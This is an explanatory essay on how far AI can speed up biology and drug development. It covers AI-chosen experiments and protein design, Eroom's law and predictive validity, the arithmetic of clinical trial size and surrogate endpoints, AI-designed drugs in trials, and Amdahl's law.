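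Testing compounds in mixtures can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain microbe. Finding it by testing one compound at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A chemist can instead give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the microbe, the matching digit of the right compound's number is 1, and if it doesn't, that digit is 0. Ten tests therefore identify the compound, and all ten can run at the same time. The method gets harder if several compounds work or if they interfere with each other.

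Many quick tests can also replace a slow one. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, running it eleven times and taking the majority result gives the right answer about 92% of the time. But this works only if the errors are independent. If a drug works in mice for a reason that doesn't apply to people, eleven mouse experiments will probably all give the same wrong answer.

The supplement uses the Human Genome Project as its precedent. The project set out in 1990 to read human DNA in fifteen years for $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and it mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and machines. Costs continued to fall afterwards. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's 2024 essay for Asimov Press, puts the cost of reading one human genome at $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, a fall of more than 140,000-fold.

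This is good evidence that clever people can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. But reading DNA was unusually easy to speed up, because researchers could cut the genome into pieces and read them all at once, without waiting for anything to grow old or fall ill. Working out what the DNA does has been much slower because it takes experiments on living things.

### Choosing better experiments

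The most direct evidence on how well AI chooses experiments comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model decided what to try and what to conclude, and the same separate AI agent wrote the code every time and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same rules, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

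Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to get equally good results. The size of the lead is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

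Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking can replace experiments, as the optimists expect. When they made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, think much longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. They then asked models to predict an experiment's score before seeing it. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the smallest error that random variation allows.

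These problems were easier in one way than most of biology, because a model could usually get an accurate score within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the human experts had been able to see their scores. The models were also worse than the best people at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the results of identical runs varied, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This would be a more serious weakness in biology, because animals vary a lot.

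None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified had a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human experts' solutions did either. The models therefore did no worse than the experts on this measure.

Reis-Filho and Chang describe a test closer to medicine, in which teams of AI agents revisited 20 major decisions by drug companies using only the evidence available at the time. The agents sometimes decided better than the companies had, but in other cases they repeated the company's mistake because nobody had yet done the experiment that would have revealed it. This is a fairly weak test of judgment, since the models may have learned in training how the drugs turned out. The repeated mistakes are more informative because they occurred despite that possible advantage.

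### Running more experiments at once

Testing many candidates at once can make up for imperfect predictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to bind to five targets in the body. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised biology programs supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

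凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design program. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news summary, one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one.

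If 10.9% of designs succeed, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.891²⁰). The success rate for the hardest target was about 1 in 64, if each target got a fifth of the designs. At that rate, testing 20 designs would give only a 27% chance, though the laboratory could still succeed by testing a few hundred. But a protein that binds to its target may also stick to other things, break down in the blood or have no useful effect.

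OpenAI also reports that an unreleased model beat RFdiffusion on a computer-only test, by 43.7% to 27.8%. This is weaker evidence than the laboratory results. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, says that such tests are often of limited value.

Robots can do some of the laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make a protein more cheaply. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier method. People still prepared and loaded the ingredients. Reis-Filho and Chang mention an earlier system, SAMPLE, in which a program chose enzymes, robots made and tested them, and the program used the results to choose more heat-resistant ones. Both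 systems made proteins in a mixture of cell parts rather than in living cells, and both had a clear measure to improve.

In other projects AI does mainly the desk work. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which took hours to do reading, planning and data analysis that would take a research team weeks or months. Robin proposed a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, but people carried out the experiments.

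Human hands and eyes remain hard to replace. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, on a project in his London laboratory that kept failing for six months, until the team found that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an unexpected oily film. A superintelligence might well think of the gasket sooner, but only if a camera or another instrument recorded the film.

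Money also limits how many experiments can run at once. Making DNA to order costs about ten cents per letter, and a protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, so the DNA for 10,000 such proteins costs about $3 million. McCarty writes that the price per letter fell 200-fold between 2000 and the early 2020s but has not fallen since 2020. A further hundredfold fall would cut the $3 million to $30,000. Better chemistry might achieve that, and AI could help develop it. The cost of animal experiments is harder to reduce, since each animal needs food, space and care for as long as the experiment lasts.

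### Running each experiment faster

Kelly's claim that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism is only partly right. Biologists often use bacteria only to copy DNA, and any fast-growing species that copies it correctly will do. The usual choice, *E. coli*, divides about every 20 minutes, but McCarty points to a salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, that takes 9.4 minutes. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which is 6 hours 40 minutes for *E. coli* and just over 3 hours for *Vibrio*. Where a cell-free mixture works, biologists don't have to wait for cells to grow.

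Human cells divide about once a day, so the same 20 doublings take 20 days. If researchers want to know how normal human cells behave, making them divide faster would change what they are studying. The same is true of whole animals. A mouse is born about three weeks after conception and takes another six to eight weeks to mature, and a study of whether a drug lengthens its life can take three years. Researchers can save time by using a worm that lives for three weeks, but a worm is less like a person, so the results are less reliable.

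Intelligence can help most with delays that the biology itself does not cause. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells can take up to a week because it involves several steps, each taking between a few hours and a day. An AI could plan the steps so that no sample sits in a fridge over the weekend, or find a method that skips some steps. McCarty thinks even a 10% improvement to a common method would matter, because more than 500,000 life scientists work in the United States alone.

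### Measuring more in each experiment

Live-seq, one of the newer methods McCarty describes, reads a cell's RNA by drawing out only a tiny amount of fluid. The cell survives, so researchers can see how it changes. Another method shows where the products of up to 10,000 genes lie inside a cell. Better measurement can also reveal things nobody was looking for. Biologists discovered a class of sugar-coated RNA only a few years ago, because the standard methods had been filtering it out.

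AI is well suited to analyzing large datasets, but measuring more about each animal doesn't replace the need to study more animals. If a researcher measures 20,000 genes in three mice given a drug and three untreated mice, using the usual 5% threshold for a significant result, about 1,000 genes will seem to respond even if the drug does nothing. Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction also hides many real effects unless the researcher adds more mice.

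### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up, and there are signs that they are. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

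The survey relies on scientists' self-reports. A longer list of ideas also isn't necessarily bad. Suppose that a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and that one idea in twenty is right. It will make one discovery every two months on average. If AI only adds ideas of the same quality, it won't change that rate. If AI ranks the list well enough that one in ten of the tested ideas is right, the laboratory will make twice as many discoveries with the same number of experiments. Reis-Filho and Chang worry that AI could instead produce plausible but weak ideas faster than anyone can rule them out.

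### Eroom's law

Drug companies' experience shows that faster tools can achieve little by themselves. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. This trend is called Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the reverse of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips.

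There are several possible reasons. Regulators began asking for more evidence, and a new drug has to compete with good older drugs that have become cheap. Many people say that researchers had already found the easy drugs, but Scannell and Bosley object that this is close to circular unless someone can say what made those drugs easy. They suggest that researchers used up the best laboratory models. Killing bacteria in a dish, for example, is a good guide to curing an infection, so it led to many antibiotics. Diseases without such a guide remained uncured, and researchers kept studying them with poor models because they had nothing better.

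The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell and Bosley noticed a rise in approvals from about 2012, which they attributed to better models of rare diseases and certain cancers with simple genetic causes. A 2020 paper that Scannell co-wrote confirmed that the trend had reversed. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024, while the industry's research spending, after inflation, grew by perhaps half. On these figures, a billion dollars bought about 1.6 times as many new drugs in 2024 as in 2010, still a small fraction of what it bought in 1950. Little of this gain can be due to AI-designed drugs, since those were still in trials.

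### Why a better test beats more testing

Scannell and Bosley's explanation depends on predictive validity, which is how well results in a laboratory model, such as a mouse or cells in a dish, predict results in people. They express it as a correlation, where 0 means the laboratory model is useless and 1 means it ranks drugs perfectly. In their mathematical model, each candidate drug has a laboratory score and a score in people, and both follow a bell curve.

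In one of their cases, a drug succeeds if it would be among the best 10% in people, and a laboratory keeps the 10% of candidates that score highest on its test. With a perfect test, the laboratory would screen ten candidates for every success it found. If the correlation between test scores and performance in people is 0.9, it screens 14. On average, 1.4 of those 14 pass the test, and one of the 1.4 would succeed in people.

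If the laboratory has only weaker tests, with a correlation of 0.7, and keeps the candidates that pass two of them, it has to screen 33 candidates per success. On average, 3.3 of those are good drugs, so the tests wrongly reject about 70% of the good ones. With three tests at a correlation of 0.6, the laboratory screens 70 candidates per success and rejects six out of seven good drugs. The drugs that pass are also less likely to work than those that pass the single good test.

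In the same model, extra testing can achieve little. A drug's chance of working in people is 1 − Φ((r − ρy)/√(1 − ρ²)), where y is its laboratory score, r is the score it needs in people, ρ is the correlation between laboratory scores and scores in people, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose one compound in 100 would work in people (r = 2.33) and the chosen compound's laboratory score is at the cutoff for the top 1 in 10,000 (y = 3.72).

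| What the laboratory does | Chance that the chosen drug works |
|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1% |
| Picks at the top 1 in 10,000, correlation 0.4 | 18% |
| Tests ten times as many, correlation 0.4 | 25% |
| Tests a hundred times as many, correlation 0.4 | 32% |
| Tests no more, but raises the correlation to 0.5 | 29% |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 increases the chance more than testing ten times as many compounds does, and nearly as much as testing a hundred times as many. If the correlation were zero, the chance would stay at 1% no matter how many compounds the laboratory tested.

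Nobody can measure these correlations accurately, because most drugs that fail in the laboratory never reach people. So it is plausible, but unproven, that falling predictive validity caused Eroom's law. There is better evidence that many current models are poor. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories cannot reproduce 75–90% of preclinical findings from leading journals. It also cites a study in which only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised trials in people.

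An AI that designs a million more molecules therefore helps much less than one that finds a better way to test them. Human genetics is one source of better tests. A 2024 study in *Nature* found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Models made from human cells are another source. In 2022 the company Emulate reported that its chips lined with human liver cells had identified 87% of the liver-damaging drugs in a test set without flagging any safe ones. The set contained only 27 drugs, and the company sells the chips, so the true figure may be lower.

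AI could also make drug selection worse. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can lower the share of chosen drugs that work, if the second test's results mostly match the first's and poorly predict how drugs act in people. A virtual mouse, made by training an AI on mouse data, could easily be such a test. Its results would match those from real mice, and researchers might take the match as confirmation.

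Commercial incentives also favour designing molecules. A company can usually patent a new molecule, but it is much harder to profit from a better model of Alzheimer's disease that every competitor can use.

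## How long trials in people must take

A drug that does well in laboratory tests still has to go through trials in people, and these usually take longer than all the work before them. OpenAI puts the median time in trials at 8.3 years, out of the 12 to 15 years between the first research and approval.

### What each phase tests

In Phase 1, doctors give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and doctors look for side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then applies to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

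The trial lengths and the first set of pass rates below come from the FDA, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The second set comes from BIO, an American industry group, and is based on how drugs fared from 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Usual length | Share that pass (FDA) | Share that passed (BIO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Several months | 70% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 29% |
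| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 58% |
| Regulator's review | About 10 months | not given | 91% |

The two sets disagree most about Phase 3. BIO's figures are probably the better guide because they count real drugs over a stated period. Multiplying them gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 is eventually approved. In BIO's count, the largest share of drugs fails in Phase 2, where a drug first has to work in patients.

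The three phases take at most about six and a half years in total, so some of the 8.3 years must fall between trials, when companies analyse results, raise money and plan the next trial. AI could shorten these gaps. According to OpenAI, however, average time in trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, although the FDA has cut its review time by more than half since 1992.

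### How many deaths a trial has to count

Suppose that doctors assign patients at random to two equal groups, give one group the drug, and compare how fast the patients die. The hazard ratio, HR, is the treated patients' risk of death at any moment divided by the other patients' risk. The number of deaths the trial needs is

4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

The 1.96 limits the chance that a useless drug will seem to make a difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 4 comes from comparing two groups. If d patients die, about half of them in each group, the random error in ln HR is roughly √(2/d + 2/d), or 2/√d. The true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times this error, and solving for d gives the formula.

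Trials of more effective drugs can be much smaller, because fewer patients have to die before the effect is clear. A trial needs about 2,800 deaths to detect the effect of a drug that cuts the risk of death by a tenth, about 380 if the drug cuts the risk by a quarter, and about 66 if it halves the risk.

How long the trial takes depends on how quickly patients die. If a cancer kills half of untreated patients within a year and the drug halves that risk, a trial that enrolls 200 patients on the same day will reach the 66 deaths it needs within ten months. If a disease kills only 2% of untreated patients a year, a trial of an equally effective drug would take about four and a half years to reach 66 deaths, even with 1,000 patients. If the drug cut the risk of death from this slower disease by only a quarter, a trial of the same size would take about 27 years.

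Recruiting more patients shortens a trial, but only up to a point. With 5,000 patients, the drug that halves the risk could be tested in only eleven months if it worked from the first day. But many treatments for slow diseases act gradually, for example by slowing the build-up of fat in the arteries. If the drug made no difference to deaths for the first three years, even a trial of 50,000 patients would take three years and about a month. A drug that prevents dementia only when people start taking it at 50 would take even longer to test, because few of them would develop dementia before 70 with or without it.

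The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, as an example in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Phase 3 trials have to wait for patients to break bones, which happens rarely and often depends on whether they fall. The trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

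Rare side effects also limit how small a trial can be. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With 100 people, the chance is less than 10%.

### Surrogate endpoints

Trials can finish sooner if doctors use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. HIV drugs reduce the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, and patients whose virus stays low tend to stay well, so researchers do not have to wait for anyone to fall ill. The first patient took the leukaemia drug Gleevec in June 1998, and the FDA was able to approve it by May 2001 because patients' blood counts returned to normal and the cells carrying the abnormal gene became rarer. Longer studies later confirmed that the drug extended patients' lives.

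Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. A 2015 study of cancer research, cited by Teslo, found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money.

Relying on surrogates has sometimes led doctors to give harmful treatments. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. A trial published in 1991 tested two of these drugs in 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, more than twice the rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 had died.

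In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumours. In the main trial the cancer took a median of 11.8 months to progress, compared with 5.9 months on chemotherapy alone, but patients did not live significantly longer. Later trials found a smaller delay and still no clear gain in survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011.

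Extra heartbeats did predict death in untreated patients, but doctors had not checked whether suppressing them prevented deaths. That required trials that measured both heartbeats and deaths. One such trial is rarely enough, since a different drug may affect the surrogate without affecting the outcome. Researchers therefore need many completed trials to see whether the drugs that improve the surrogate most also help patients most.

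Getting regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay mostly on companies keeping their trial data separate, weak funding, and a slow and unclear approval process. An AI with access to all the data could perhaps have saved years, because the long trials were already over. It would have much less useful data for ageing, since no drug has been shown to lengthen healthy human life.

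### Amodei and Teslo on faster trials

In August 2026 an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, set out two views of how to speed up trials. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei expects AI to lead to many more drugs reaching regulators, with larger effects and fewer side effects, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. He says drugs usually spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because of the assumption that most candidates don't work. He thinks AI will overload the system unless it is reformed.

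Amodei wants regulators to decide now what it would take for them to accept AI predictions in place of some tests. His examples include predicting how a drug moves through the body, whether it is toxic and what dose to give, as well as finding new surrogate endpoints. He also asks regulators to take seriously treatments that "work really well out of the blue", but says he does not want "snake-oil drugs".

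Teslo's article came out in February and responds to an interview, not to this essay. In the interview, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo objects that he confused a trial's chance of success with its length. Her main example is osteoporosis. Drug tests in rats with their ovaries removed predict results in women so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development, because the trials are so long and expensive.

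This is good evidence that a high success rate doesn't make trials short, but weaker evidence about the much stronger drugs that Amodei expects. The rat test identifies drugs that work but doesn't make them more effective, and a new osteoporosis drug has to improve on treatments that already prevent many fractures. A trial of a drug with a far larger effect would need fewer fractures to show that the drug works. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug is overwhelmingly effective, but says this is not a general solution.

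Amodei is also right that the amount of proof needed depends on how many of the drugs being tested work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter final trials and one in ten works. Trials with the error rates above would detect 80 of the 100 that work, and about 22 of the 900 that don't would look helpful by chance. A drug with one positive trial would then have a 78% chance of working, which helps explain why regulators have traditionally asked for two. If half the drugs worked, that chance would be 97%. But regulators would have to see AI-designed drugs succeed in ordinary trials before they could know that the success rate had risen.

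Teslo wants to make early trials faster and more numerous. These small trials mainly show how a drug and a disease behave in people, and AI needs such data to design better drugs. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator, whereas American researchers also have to go through the FDA. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients the drug in about half the time American sites take.

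The two proposals are mostly compatible. Both Amodei and Teslo want better surrogates, although Transformer points out that the argument is somewhat circular, since AI needs data from trials to find the surrogates that would make trials faster. They differ more on how far regulators should relax the final trials. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will use faster discovery to argue for smaller and shorter trials, and sometimes for skipping traditional trials of effectiveness. It says the FDA should resist these arguments. The history of surrogates supports that caution, at least for drugs whose benefit is not obvious within a few months.

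### Drugs designed with AI

As of mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. People disagree about which drugs count, because AI may have found the protein to target, designed the molecule, or only helped to choose between molecules.

Rentosertib has the best claim to being a drug discovered by AI. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company that developed it, says one of its AI programs identified the protein TNIK as a target and another generated the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for the last tests before human trials.

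In a Phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that side effects were about as common in every group. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 ml on the placebo. This result is promising but could still be luck, because each group had only about 18 patients and the published 95% confidence intervals (10.9 to 185.9 ml and −116.1 to 75.6 ml) together imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about −11 to 248 ml.

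The first patient in the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib received the drug in September 2026. The trial will treat about 320 patients for a year, and its registry entry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Volunteers first took rentosertib around the end of 2021, so by then trials in people will have taken nearly eight years. Insilico says that early discovery usually takes two and a half to four years and now takes the company 12 to 18 months, a saving of one to three years.

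Trials in this disease usually measure breathing because detecting a modest effect on deaths would take too many patients. If untreated patients live for a median of three years and the drug halves their risk of death, the formula gives 66 necessary deaths, which would occur among 320 patients in about 16 months. If the drug cut the risk by a quarter, the trial would need about 380 deaths, more than the number of patients.

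Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closest to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Results this good had usually required injected drugs (AJMC, 2026). At 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, an older pill that blocks the same protein (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027.

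AI played a smaller part in this drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a protein already known as a drug target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

Zasocitinib shows that a drug can take years to test even when its effect is large. About 70% of patients improved on the drug and 12% on the placebo, so around two dozen patients would probably have been enough to show that it works. Takeda, which now owns the drug, has results from nearly 3,000 because it also had to look for rare side effects and compare the drug with existing ones. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so a decision will have taken about seven years, even though doctors can see the benefit within four months.

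A third drug, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so patients need an injection only every six months. Treatment began around January 2026 in two Phase 3 trials of 786 patients each, but the company does not expect to finish recruiting until the first half of 2028. Faster recruitment could shorten trials like these without changing the evidence they provide, and AI may help by matching patients to trials.

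Other drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

The most cited comparison of success rates, a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, and that 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. The Phase 1 result suggests that AI helps companies choose molecules that are safe to take. The Phase 2 result is very weak evidence that AI drugs do better than others, because even if each had only the ordinary 29% chance of passing, four or more out of ten would pass about a third of the time.

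If both rates held up and these drugs did as well as others in Phase 3 and at review, about 18% of those entering trials would be approved, more than twice the usual share. Santoro (2026) doubts that AI has changed the economics that much, because finding molecules was never the expensive step or the one where most drugs fail. The Phase 3 results due by 2029 will be a fairer test.

### Whether simulated patients could replace trials

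Simulated patients have already replaced some tests. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of 300 people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. The model was good enough because researchers had measured in detail how blood sugar responds to food and insulin. Developers still had to test their pumps on people.

A model can also replace the untreated group with what Amodei calls a synthetic control arm. If researchers knew exactly how fast untreated patients die, the 4 in the formula would become a 1, and a trial of a drug that cuts the risk by a quarter would need about 95 deaths instead of 380. But the model has to learn from patients outside the trial, who may be sicker than those who join it. If that makes their risk of death 25% higher, a useless drug will seem to cut deaths by a fifth.

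An AI can forecast how each patient in a trial would do without treatment. It is safer to use these forecasts alongside a randomly chosen placebo group than in place of one. Statisticians can then adjust for the differences between patients' outcomes that the forecasts explain. If forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs 25% fewer patients (0.5² = 0.25). Poor forecasts reduce the size of the trial by less, but they don't make a useless drug look good. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022. The method makes trials smaller, but patients given the drug still have to take it for just as long.

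For drugs already in use, medical records can sometimes predict what a trial would find. In 2023 Shirley Wang and colleagues at Harvard reported using American insurance records to imitate 32 trials. Their results had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones for the 16 trials they could copy closely, but only 0.53 for the other 16. A new drug has no such records, so researchers would have to predict its effects by simulating the biology, and AI models cannot yet do this reliably even for single cells.

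Suppose a future model could predict with 90% accuracy whether a drug works, both for drugs that work and for drugs that don't. If one drug in ten works, then out of 1,000 drugs the model would pick 90 of the 100 that work and 90 of the 900 that don't. Half of its picks would be useless, so doctors could not prescribe them based on its predictions alone. The model would still be very useful for choosing which drugs to test, because one positive trial would raise a picked drug's chance of working from 50% to about 97%. Researchers would also have to compare its predictions with the results of many trials to know that it was 90% accurate.

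## Adding up the steps from idea to cure

A cure can take much longer than the laboratory work and trials for a single drug. Doctors may wait decades for a missing fact, a tool, or a way to get a treatment to everyone who needs it. Better thinking would shorten some of these waits far more than others.

### Where the time went in three cases

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use 340 days later, on 18 December.

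| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Making and checking the first batch, up to the first injection on 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, up to the start of the final trial on 27 July | 133 |
| Final trial in about 30,000 people, up to the main result on 30 November | 126 |
| Regulator's review | 18 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. But the design took only two days because researchers had already done most of the work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that the immune system tolerates it. In 2017 another group published a way to hold the spike protein of a related virus in the shape a vaccine needs.

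The final trial had to last more than six weeks, because volunteers had two injections 28 days apart and researchers counted cases only from 14 days after the second. It then moved quickly because Covid was spreading fast and the vaccine worked very well. Of the 196 people who fell ill, 185 had received the placebo.

Sickle-cell disease took much longer. In 1949 Linus Pauling and his colleagues showed that patients have abnormal haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A gene-editing treatment that switches fetal haemoglobin back on won approval in Britain in November 2023 and in the United States a month later, 74 years after Pauling's paper. The first sickle-cell patient had received it in July 2019, so testing it in people took a little over four years, or about 6% of those 74 years.

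For most of the other 70 years, researchers did not know which gene to edit and had no good way to edit it. In 2008 they showed that a gene called BCL11A turns off fetal haemoglobin. In 2012 others showed that CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence against viruses, can cut DNA at a chosen place. Even a brilliant reader of Pauling's paper could not have deduced either fact from it, but might have thought of experiments that would have revealed them sooner. The disease is also not yet solved, if that means treating nearly everyone who has it. The treatment costs $2.2 million in the United States and requires chemotherapy, and most patients live in Africa.

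Edward Jenner tested an effective smallpox vaccine in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. The last natural case occurred in October 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. Nobody sequenced the virus's full genome until the 1990s, so the delay between vaccine and eradication had little to do with molecular understanding.

Better ideas did help. In the 1950s Leslie Collier developed a reliable way to freeze-dry the vaccine so that it survived tropical heat. In 1966 William Foege, who was short of vaccine in Nigeria, stopped an outbreak by vaccinating people around each case instead of the whole population. The intensified worldwide campaign began in 1967 and took about ten years. A superintelligence might have suggested both methods earlier, but governments would still have had to pay for the campaign and let the vaccinators in.

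### What faster thinking saves

If thinking takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, it then takes f/s, while everything else still takes 1 − f. The whole job therefore speeds up by

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If thinking takes half the time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.8, and making it a thousand times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1.998. The limit is 2, however fast the thinking becomes. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the limit is 10. Design took two of the 342 days between the Covid sequence and the authorised vaccine, so faster design could have sped up the whole process by a factor of at most 1.006.

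The law assumes that the other steps stay the same, but a better thinker may need fewer of them, like the AI that built a fusion reactor with six prototypes instead of twenty. To allow for this, a formula has to include how well thinking can replace experiments.

### How well thinking can replace experiments

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of experiments doubles relative to that of thinking, a laboratory that wants the most progress for its money will use 2^σ times as much thinking per experiment. That factor is 4 if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 if σ is 0.5, because thinking is then a poor replacement for experiments.

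Let T be the amount of thinking and E the number of experiments, both relative to today. If the two have equal weight, research output relative to today is

(½Tʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes √(TE). The table shows how much output rises if thinking increases and the number of experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity | 1,000 times more thinking | 1,000,000 times more thinking |
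|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 250,500-fold |

At 0.5, the formula gives the same result as Amdahl's law when thinking takes half the time. Extra thinking soon stops helping if the value is below 1, but the gain has no limit at 1 or above.

Much of the dispute between Kelly and the optimists is about this number, although neither side puts it that way. Kelly's strongest point is that nobody can cure a disease without experiments, which he thinks will keep the gains small. But even at an elasticity of 1, where zero experiments give zero output, a thousand times as much thinking with the same number of experiments gives 32 times as much progress. So the gains can be large even if experiments are essential.

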